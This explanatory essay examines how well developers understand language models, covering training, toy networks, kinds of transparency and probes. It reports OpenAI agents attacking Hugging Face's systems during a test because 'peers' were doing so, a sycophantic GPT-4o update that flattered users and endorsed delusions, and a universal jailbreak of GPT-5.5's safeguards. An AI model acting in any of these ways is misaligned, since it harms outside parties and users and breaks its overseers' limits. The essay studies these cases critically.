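# How far humans understand deployed AI systems, and the limits of interpretability

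## How a language model is made, and why its makers say they do not understand it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The companies that build the models know exactly how they were made, since they chose the design, gathered the text and ran the training procedure. Yet many of the people who do this work say publicly that they do not understand how the finished models work, and a research field called interpretability is trying to find out.

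### A network of numbers

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure loosely based on the brain. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. (Many current networks use a smoother function instead of this sharp cutoff at zero.) The output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, early networks had only one or two layers because training took so much computation. In the early 2000s Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found ways to train networks with more layers, and called the result deep learning.

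A network works on numbers, so the program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which layers of neurons alternate with attention layers. The attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, so that the numbers for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The last layer gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token.

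A network's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Weights are one kind of parameter, though people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. Parameters stay the same from one question to the next, while the network computes new activations for each input. A large model has billions or even trillions of parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explained in April 2025 that researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance.

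### Training

A language model's makers use a procedure to find the values of its parameters. The procedure starts with random values, which produce gibberish. It then gives the model a snippet of real text, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that actually came next, and turns the mismatch into a single number, the error. The error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. This is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent, 0.7 for 50 per cent, and zero for 100 per cent. For each parameter, an algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the parameter a little in that direction.

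A single weight can show how training works. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight, w = 0.5. For the input 2 it gives 1, but the right answer is 3. If the error is the square of the gap, it is 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is −2 × 2 × (3 − 1) = −8, which is negative, so raising w slightly will lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. Training a language model consists of steps like this one on billions of weights at once, and Quanta Magazine puts the number of word predictions involved in the trillions. Nobody inspects the individual changes or decides what any one weight should do.

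At the end of this stage the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Later training, called post-training, shapes how a chatbot behaves. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, lists its main parts: teaching the model to follow instructions, giving it feedback from people, and rewarding it for working through hard problems step by step. All of this changes the same parameters as the earlier training. Developers who want a model to refuse dangerous requests normally reward refusals, which shifts the parameters until refusals become likely, rather than writing a rule into the model.

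### What the numbers leave out

Developers therefore have exact knowledge of the architecture, the training procedure, every weight, and every activation in any given run. Trott points out that for closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the company's staff have this knowledge, though it may be spread among many people. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can have most of it. In Harvard's interview *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies models that process images, rejects the usual term "black box" in favor of "glass box", because all the weights are in plain view and "we just don't know what it means yet."

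A very small network shows how someone can see everything and still be in the dark. It has two neurons, A and B, and ten weights, each either +1 or −1. It reads two numbers, first x and then y:

- after x: A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, −x)
- after y: new A = max(0, −A + B + y) and new B = max(0, A − B − y)
- at the end: first output = new A − new B, and second output = new B − new A

Anyone can run it by hand. For x = 3 and y = 5, A becomes 3 and B becomes 0. Then the new A is −3 + 0 + 5 = 2. The sum for the new B is −2, so the new B is 0. The outputs are 2 and −2. Here are three runs.

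| x | y | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| −4 | 1 | 5 | −5 |

The reader now has every weight and operation, and can compute as many activations as they like, but may still not see what the network is for. It finds the smaller of two numbers. After the first step, A − B equals x for any x, so the two outputs are always y − x and x − y, and the first output is larger exactly when x is the smaller number. This explanation covers all inputs at once, but someone had to work it out because it appears nowhere among the ten weights.

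The weights come from *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety. ARC wrote these ten weights by hand after studying a network of the same shape whose weights came from training. The trained network was messier, and to explain it ARC had to divide all possible pairs of inputs into six regions and check each one. In two of the regions, the weights the network gives the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,000, and this small difference accounts for its error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000.

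Networks quickly become harder to understand as they grow. The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what several of its sixteen neurons compute (one holds roughly the largest of the numbers before the last one), but most of the others have too many strong connections to be analysed in the same way. ARC's standard is strict, because it wants an explanation good enough to derive the network's accuracy from. By a looser standard, one could say that ARC understands the 432-parameter network fairly well. But any chatbot can do this network's task, and a model with 100 billion parameters is more than 200 million times as large.

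For a language model, the gap affects both explaining past answers and predicting new ones. A developer can list every multiplication that led to a particular sentence, but the list does not explain, in terms a person could use, why the model wrote that sentence and not another. Predicting a new answer from the parameters and activations is also difficult, and Quanta Magazine's comment on trying is "Good luck". The developer can instead run the model on a new question, but cannot do so for every question, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of only twenty tokens.

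Trott also points out that a model trained to predict words becomes sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story knows. No one has a theory for predicting which abilities a model will develop. He compares this to people training a machine of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding to their surprise that it has learned to drive.

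Some researchers think the field already knows, more or less, how these models work, and Trott reports that a reviewer criticised one of his manuscripts on that ground. The reviewer is right in the sense that every operation is known. But a person can know every operation in the ten-weight network without knowing that it picks the smaller number. There are several kinds and degrees of understanding, and the reviewer and Trott probably mean different ones.

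### What deployment adds

Most people use language models only through deployed AI systems, in which a company has added other components to the model. Before the user's first message, the company usually inserts instructions that the user does not see, which may set the tone or rule out certain subjects. Tools let the model's output start a web search, run a program or send an email, and the results come back to the model as further input. Filters check what goes in and what comes out, and other software monitors use. The company can change any of these components, or the model itself, without renaming the product. Two products with identical weights can therefore behave differently, and a strange answer may come from the hidden instructions rather than the weights.

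Transformer's newsletter article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards around OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 before launch. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, so its findings were about a system that differed from the one released to the public.

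A model's behaviour also depends on its tools and on the other agents around it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks through tools) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside firm, during a test. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, quote from one agent's written reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That text may not reflect what drove the agent. If it does, the behaviour of other agents was part of the cause, and a study of the weights alone would not have revealed it. The outside investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

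### Who says that nobody understands these systems

The most quoted statement comes from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A few paragraphs later he made the narrower claim, which is much easier to defend, that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others.

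In the Quanta Magazine article of the same month, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared making a language model to growing a tomato plant. One plants a seed, waters it and weeds around it, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told an audience at the Vatican that AI models remain "in important ways mysterious even to those of us who train them" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said "We certainly have not solved interpretability" at a summit in Geneva in 2024, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported a year later.

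In September 2026, Altman wrote that AI is becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this." VandeHei and Allen set this remark in the same context, but it is about what the technology will do to the world rather than how models work. Someone could understand every circuit in a model and still not know its effects on the world, just as knowing how a car engine works does not tell anyone what cars will do to cities.

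These statements come from fewer independent sources than it appears. Amodei takes part of his argument from Olah, his co-founder, and thanks Wattenberg for comments on a draft. He also writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, so his company gains if others come to think the problem important. But people with no stake in Anthropic, including Trott, reach much the same view, and the ARC result does not depend on anyone's word. VandeHei and Allen also report that every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing, which suggests that the laboratories do not already know.

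### "Grown, not built"

Amodei credits Olah with what has become the standard short explanation, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". In ordinary software, by contrast, a video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it to, Amodei writes. People also programmed the behavior of some famous older AI systems. One was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It assigned values to positions up to twelve moves ahead, using rules its designers had written, and there was "no mystery around what was going on inside", according to Oliver Whang in the New York Times Magazine (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

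Amodei explains in a footnote that someone growing a plant chooses the species, water, light and perhaps a trellis, which roughly determine where it grows but not its exact shape. Developers likewise choose a model's architecture, the broad kind of data and the training algorithm, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from those choices. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than in traditional software, and that "you're sort of growing it."

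Trott likes that the phrase acknowledges people's role, since farmers grow things on purpose, and that it shows how someone can create a thing without fully understanding it. But he objects that it does not convey *what* is missing from that understanding. He would rather say that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. The plant comparison also misleads in a way he does not mention, because post-training deliberately pushes a model towards particular conduct, more as a breeder or trainer would than a gardener. When this works, developers get the behaviour they wanted without knowing what inside the model produces it.

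People who doubt that this lack of understanding is unprecedented often point to the steam engine. According to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*, James Watt began his great improvements to the engine in the 1760s, but thermodynamics, the science of heat, was firmly established only after 1850, and largely because of the engine. For most of a century, then, people relied on machines whose principles nobody could properly state. AI companies defend themselves in a similar way, arguing, according to Axios, that people need not fully understand a technology to tame or trust it.

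The comparison is fair in that engine builders lacked a general theory of heat, and developers of language models lack a general theory of which abilities training will produce. But engine builders knew what the piston and each valve were for, having put them there, while developers do not know what most of a model's parts are for. To that extent, "unprecedented" is justified despite the objection. Developers do have far better access, however. Students of heat had to build instruments before they could measure what went on inside a cylinder, whereas researchers can read every quantity in a neural network, change any of them, and run the model again.

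## What it means to understand an AI system, and in what degrees

Trott and the reviewer who criticised his manuscript could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether anyone understands it, because people use "understand" to mean different things. Some mean the ability to predict what a system will do, and others mean the ability to explain what it has done. A person may understand how engineers trained a model without understanding what the training produced. An engineer may also know things about the model that a user cannot find out.

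### What understanding lets a person do

People who claim to understand a machine usually mean that they can do at least one of five things:

- predict what it will do with a new input, without simply running it
- control it, by changing it so that it behaves as they want
- explain a past output by naming what caused it
- answer "what if" questions, about how the output would have changed if something else had been different
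- certify that it will never do some particular thing

Someone who has worked out the ten-weight network from the previous section can do all five. They know that its outputs are y − x and x − y, so they can predict which output will be larger for any pair of numbers. They can swap the outputs to make the network find the larger number. They can explain that the first output was positive for 3 and 5 because 3 is less than 5, and add that it would have been negative if y had been 1. They can certify that the two outputs will never both be positive, since each is the negative of the other.

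People can often predict, explain or control something without being able to do all three. Sailors had tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides, and geologists can explain an earthquake afterwards but cannot predict its date. Like the sailors, chatbot developers can often predict what a model will do without being able to explain why, and training also gives them some control over it.

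Certifying is the hardest of the five for anyone who has to rely on testing. If a developer tries n random prompts and none goes wrong, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be as high as three in a million. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If each sent one prompt a week, that rate would mean 1,500 failures a week. The calculation also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but people attempting a jailbreak deliberately write prompts that don't.

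Several philosophers have built accounts of understanding around abilities like these. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), points out that a person can learn from an expert why something is so and still not understand it. On her account, they must also be able to explain it in their own words and apply the explanation to similar cases. A user who hears that a filter blocked their message because of one word knows why it happened, but understands it only if they can say roughly which other words the filter would block. Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), argues that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who grasps the molecular theory of gases knows at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. By this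 standard, a person does not come to understand a language model just by running it and seeing what it outputs.

Understanding also comes in degrees, and a person can have some of it while believing something that is partly false. In *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), Catherine Elgin gives the example of a child who learns that humans descended from apes. A biologist would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape, but Elgin thinks the child has begun to understand evolution. The sentence "A chatbot predicts the next word" is similar. It leaves out post-training and the mechanism, yet a person who believes it will be less surprised when a chatbot invents a plausible book title. For AI systems, we can often state the degree of understanding quite precisely, by specifying which inputs an explanation covers and how much of the behaviour it leaves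 out. ARC's account of its trained two-number network covers every pair of inputs and even the errors, while its account of the 432-parameter network omits most of the neurons.

"What if" questions matter most to people who have to act on a system's output. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that must decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first the staff use a simple score. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) adds 1, age over 65 adds half a point, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients who score 2 or more go to the specialist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. When a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and everyone can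 see that the troponin result made the difference. Later the clinic adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

The scenario is invented, and a current chatbot might be more helpful than the one in it. A developer could also answer the doctor's question for this patient by rerunning the chatbot a thousand times with only the troponin line changed, but the nurse would still have no rule for the next patient. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable to its users only to the extent that it gives them something stable to check, change and argue about, and that access to its internals does not provide this by itself. They accept that studying the internals can help with analysis and debugging. A discovery about the internals might therefore greatly improve a developer's understanding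 without improving a nurse's.

### The algorithm, the weights and the single run

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three things a person can know about a complicated program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the program's algorithm, the high-level rules by which it turns input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, with particular data on a particular machine.

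A person can have one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Creel, a philosopher of science, describes two software packages that cosmologists used for the same well-understood calculation. A team that compared their results found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about, so people who knew the algorithm did not know what the code was doing. Run transparency can fail separately. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope hanging from a high-altitude balloon and corrupt the data, and reading the program would not reveal that.

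Creel notes that one can in principle trace how every neuron in a neural network responds to an image and still not learn why the network classified it correctly. She says such a network lacks functional transparency. In a footnote she adds that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one it produces. This distinction largely settles the dispute between Trott and his reviewer. Developers wrote the training algorithm and know it completely, but nobody wrote the algorithm that the finished model uses to answer a question.

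The ten-weight network and a chatbot compare as follows.

| Kind of transparency | Ten-weight network | Chatbot built on a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | It subtracts each number from the other; the larger result marks the smaller number | Developers know the training algorithm, but only fragments of the one that training produced |
| Structural | The first step stores x as A − B, and the second combines it with y | Developers can see every weight, but not what most of them contribute |
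| Run | For 3 and 5, A is 3 and B is 0, and the outputs are 2 and −2 | The developer can record everything, including hidden instructions and search results; the user sees little beyond the conversation |

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reach a similar view through the cognitive scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system must cover the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical system that carries out the procedure. Researchers cannot predict many of a language model's capabilities, as Trott also observed, even though all three parts of this account seem easy to give. Engineers understand the chips, the software specifies a series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective. One reason for the unpredictability is surely that the objective specifies what training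 rewarded, which may be quite different from the problem the model is solving when it answers a question about a contract.

### Who understands, and what keeps others from it

Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes use "opacity" for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of a person trying to know about it. The second use is more helpful here because the same chatbot is far more opaque to its users than to the company that runs it.

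Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) describes three sources of opacity: secrecy by companies and governments, most people's lack of the technical training to follow an explanation, and machine learning itself, together with the scale at which it has to operate to be useful. Disclosure would help with secrecy and teaching with lack of training, but only research can help when nobody has an explanation. Creel writes only about the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access.

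A developer's engineers face mostly the opacity of machine learning. An outside auditor also faces secrecy. A user faces both and usually lacks technical training, but can see their own conversations. Members of the public may not see even that. For example, an applicant whose CV a model has ranked may never learn that a model was involved.

The best measure of secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many uses, and the index scores each developer on 100 questions about what it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which thirteen companies average 40.69 out of 100. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still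 reporting that edition in October 2026. The table gives the highest and lowest scores and some from the middle. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model used to judge each company, and most companies have since released newer ones.

| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | 66 |
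| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba in a middle group with an average score of 36. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. These companies know how many parameters their models have, and when outsiders don't, it is because the companies keep the number secret.

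The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since 2024 may overstate how much less open the companies have become, because the team added questions and raised the standard for several old ones, but some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation its training took in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent to 30. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that most developers also keep their training code private, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or test a model under their own conditions. Governments and selected auditors may know more than the index suggests, since Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information in private.

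DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their models but still score 32 and 26. Anyone with enough hardware can download such a model and trace every step of a run without knowing what data it was trained on. IBM's score of 95 does not measure how much of its model's behaviour IBM understands, since a company could answer all 100 questions and still have no idea why its model produced one word rather than another. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* argues more generally that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works.

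### Complexity, and three hard cases

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that how well we can use a model to understand something in the world depends on the evidence connecting the two, not on the model's complexity. She calls a shortage of this evidence "link uncertainty". One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, in which residents on a grid move house when too few of their neighbours are like them. One can learn from it that mild preferences may produce sharply divided neighbourhoods, without knowing how the programmer wrote the code. How much one learns about real cities depends on the evidence that real people move for such reasons.

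She extends the argument to neural networks. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can add to doctors' understanding, because a great deal of independent research links the appearance of moles to disease. A network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces adds little, however accurate it is, because the evidence for a biological link is poor. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have objected that this works only for a weak notion of understanding. They argue that scientists must also understand the network if they are to explain a phenomenon with it. Their objection seems right for explanation, though a weaker understanding may give a doctor much of what she needs.

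Sullivan's argument does not show that developers understand their models, because for a developer the model itself is the thing to be understood. Still, her criterion carries over rather well. The value of a simple explanation of how a model does arithmetic depends on the evidence linking that explanation to what the model does. A billion other parameters need not matter if they play no part in arithmetic. Whether complexity blocks understanding in practice therefore depends on how far such simple explanations hold, which cannot be determined from the model's size alone.

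Simplicity does not guarantee understanding either. The Collatz map halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. If you repeat this starting from 26, you reach 1 in 10 steps, and from 28 you reach it in 18. From 27 it takes 111 steps, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232 on the way. Computers have checked every starting number up to more than 10^20 and all of them reach 1, but nobody has proved that every number does. A schoolchild can have all three of Creel's kinds of transparency here and still be unable to predict how many steps a large number will take, or to guarantee that it will ever reach 1. Creel acknowledges in a note that one cannot predict the output of some computations without completing them.

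Mathematicians do partly understand the Collatz map, though. An odd number n leads to 3n + 1, which is always even, and if the numbers behave like random ones, two halvings follow on average before the next odd number. Each round therefore multiplies the number by about 3/4, which is why the sequences tend to come down. This explains the general tendency well but explains almost nothing about the sequence that starts at 27. Explanations of language models may often be similar, accounting for general tendencies but not for particular cases. Predicting a model may also be hard partly because its computation is long, and even a complete account of the mechanism would not remove that difficulty.

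A second hard case is a chatbot that consists only of a table, with a row for every possible twenty-token prompt and a ready-made reply in each row. The table would have 10^100 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the program only finds the prompt's row and copies out the reply. Anyone who knows this knows the algorithm and how the code carries it out, and can explain any reply by pointing to its row. They still cannot say why the replies make sense, because that depends on whoever filled in the table. Knowing an algorithm is therefore of little use unless it is much shorter than the list of cases it covers. A smaller table would still be easy to certify, since a computer could search it for forbidden replies, so certification does not always require understanding.

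Aspirin is the third case. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and John Vane worked out in 1971 that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. For seventy years doctors could predict its usual effects and choose a dose without knowing how it worked. That understanding was useful for treating patients, and people who think society can manage AI in the same way have a point. But experience with patients could not prove that the drug was harmless. Researchers did not connect it with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections, until around 1980. Knowing the mechanism was not enough to ensure safety either. Chemists used it to design more selective painkillers, and Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

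Evidence about a drug also stays relevant longer than evidence about a chatbot. The aspirin molecule was the same in 1971 as in 1899, so evidence about it could accumulate for decades. A company may change the model behind a chatbot several times a year, and each change weakens the evidence that users and testers have gathered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One such change shows how the different abilities work in practice. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, praised bad ideas and, by OpenAI's own account, also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had already released several updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. This chronology comes mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

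| Ability | What people at OpenAI could do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but no test before launch measured it | Before 24 April |
| Detect | They saw from early use and users' feedback that the model was not behaving as they wanted | By 27 April |
| Control | They changed the hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version | 27 to 29 April |
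| Explain | They published a brief explanation, then a longer and more tentative one | 29 April and 2 May |
| Answer "what if" | They reported no experiment showing which change caused the fault | – |
| Certify | They wrote that their evaluations would not catch everything | 2 May |

Detecting a problem takes very little understanding, so it is not on the list of five abilities. Millions of people noticed in a weekend what OpenAI's tests had missed. The test results had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched because of these results, a decision it later called wrong.

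Accounts differ on how clearly the testers saw the problem. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If the newspaper is right, some people at the company predicted the fault, and the company failed in deciding whom to believe. In March, before the update, the company's leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to the same newspaper's report in The Star, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The update was therefore probably not the whole problem, and going back to the previous version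 may not have fixed it.

OpenAI's control over ChatGPT was impressive by the standards of most technologies. Late on Sunday 27 April, its engineers rewrote the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model, and this alone removed much of the harm. They did not have to change the weights or know what had happened inside them. The next day they began to restore the old model, which took about 24 hours. By then there were widespread complaints that the chatbot supported even delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) reports that Altman had also admitted it had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

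The explanation was the weakest part. In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later it wrote that it had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part".

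In Creel's terms, the explanation concerns the training algorithm. OpenAI did not mention any study of the model's activations in either statement, or identify what inside the new version produced the flattery. For the explanation to answer a "what if" question, OpenAI could have retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal and checked whether the flattery disappeared, then done the same for the other changes. It may have done this, but it did not report doing so in either statement.

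Burrell's distinction also helps sort out who knew what. Users could not have worked out the cause in April, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and its release notes gave little detail about the changes. The company fixed much of this secrecy, or at least poor communication, by publishing the second statement. But before the launch, even people inside the company did not know how several harmless-looking changes would combine, so that gap in knowledge was not due to secrecy.

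### The claim that no one understands AI

The developers' statements in the previous section rest on an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. A person understands an AI system only if they can say, in terms people can follow, why it gives the outputs it gives.
2. For a large language model, this requires knowledge of the algorithm that training produced.
3. Nobody has that knowledge, except in fragments.
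4. So nobody understands large language models.

The standard for understanding in step 1 is demanding and all or nothing. On Elgin's view, the child with her apes understands something, and so do developers who know how training works and can usually predict which way a change in the reward will push behaviour. A more careful conclusion would be that nobody understands these models well enough to explain most individual outputs, which is close to Amodei's narrower claim about the choice of words in a summary.

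Step 2 is also too strong. OpenAI's explanation of the flattery may well be correct, and it answers a "why" question without referring to anything inside the model. Similarly, long before anyone found the gene responsible, biologists used natural selection to explain why dark peppered moths became common in sooty woods. But such explanations account for tendencies, and people can seldom use them to work out why the model gave one user a particular answer or to predict what it will do in a situation unlike those in training.

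Step 3 is the one that research could overturn, and the fragments have been growing. Its "nobody" holds even if everyone's knowledge is pooled, because for most parts of a language model, nobody knows what the part is for. No single engineer understands an airliner either, but the manufacturer does, because somebody knows what each part is for, as with the steam engine.

People often conclude from "nobody understands these models" that "nobody can control them". Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute this inference in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that neural networks are "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change everything inside them with almost no effort. A parent or a dog trainer can see hardly anything happening in the brain they are trying to influence and must rely on rewards and example, whereas a developer can use the training algorithm to adjust every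 weight directly towards a chosen target. Belrose and Pope reason that if people manage to bring up decent children with such poor tools, they should find it easier to produce well-behaved AI.

They are right that developers have this access and that it matters. OpenAI more or less restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in a day, which nobody can do with a child. But "white box" in their sense describes what developers can see and alter, while the statement that nobody understands a model is about what they can explain. Both can be true of the same network. OpenAI could see every weight and still did not learn from them that its update would flatter people.

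How much control the access gives a developer depends on the kind of fault. The algorithm Belrose and Pope have in mind moves the weights towards whatever target the developer can measure. In April 2025 OpenAI, with complete access to its model, trained it towards a mixture of targets, one of which rewarded flattery. Its launch tests did not measure flattery, so nothing in the training or the checks counteracted it enough. Once people noticed the fault, access let OpenAI repair it quickly. The case for white boxes is therefore strong for faults that appear soon and often, as this one did, and weaker for faults that appear only in rare circumstances or look like good behaviour to whoever is rating the answers. For those, a developer would want to know what the model is computing, which they can study with this access but still have to work out.

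Most AI researchers in a 2023 survey did not expect users to gain this kind of knowledge soon. The survey, run by AI Impacts, asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system could correctly explain its internal decision process in a way humans can understand. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that only about a fifth of those who answered thought this more likely than not. The result is hard to attribute to doubts about interpretability alone. Users can know the true reasons only if somebody can find them, the company passes them on, and users can follow them, and a researcher who doubted any one of these would have given a low answer. The respondents also answered before chatbots commonly wrote out their working, which gives users something that looks like a reason, whether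 or not it is the true one.

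## How researchers read the inside of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model from its internal computations. Researchers know only fragments of the algorithm that training produces, and they have found most of them in one of two ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Some researchers start with a concept, such as deception, and look for activations that correspond to it. Others divide the network into parts and try to work out what each part does.

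### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one that detects harmful requests, researchers collect some thousands of requests and label each as harmful or harmless. They run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer. Then they fit a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum comes out high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The usual probe computes

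p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting changes only w and b and leaves the model as it was.

A 2026 guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on texts about cats. The crudest probe uses these averages as its weights. If a new sentence has activations (0.7, 0.2, 0.3), its score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.665. A sentence with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores only 0.08, so the first sentence is more likely to be about cats. Geometrically, the averages define a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the probe measures how far along that direction the new activations lie.

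If a probe's scores are accurate on texts that were not used to fit it, researchers can conclude that the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not yet that the model uses it. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x) could be added to the ten-weight network that finds the smaller of two numbers, with every weight leading out of the neuron set to zero. A probe could read any positive x from this neuron perfectly, even though the neuron has no effect on the output.

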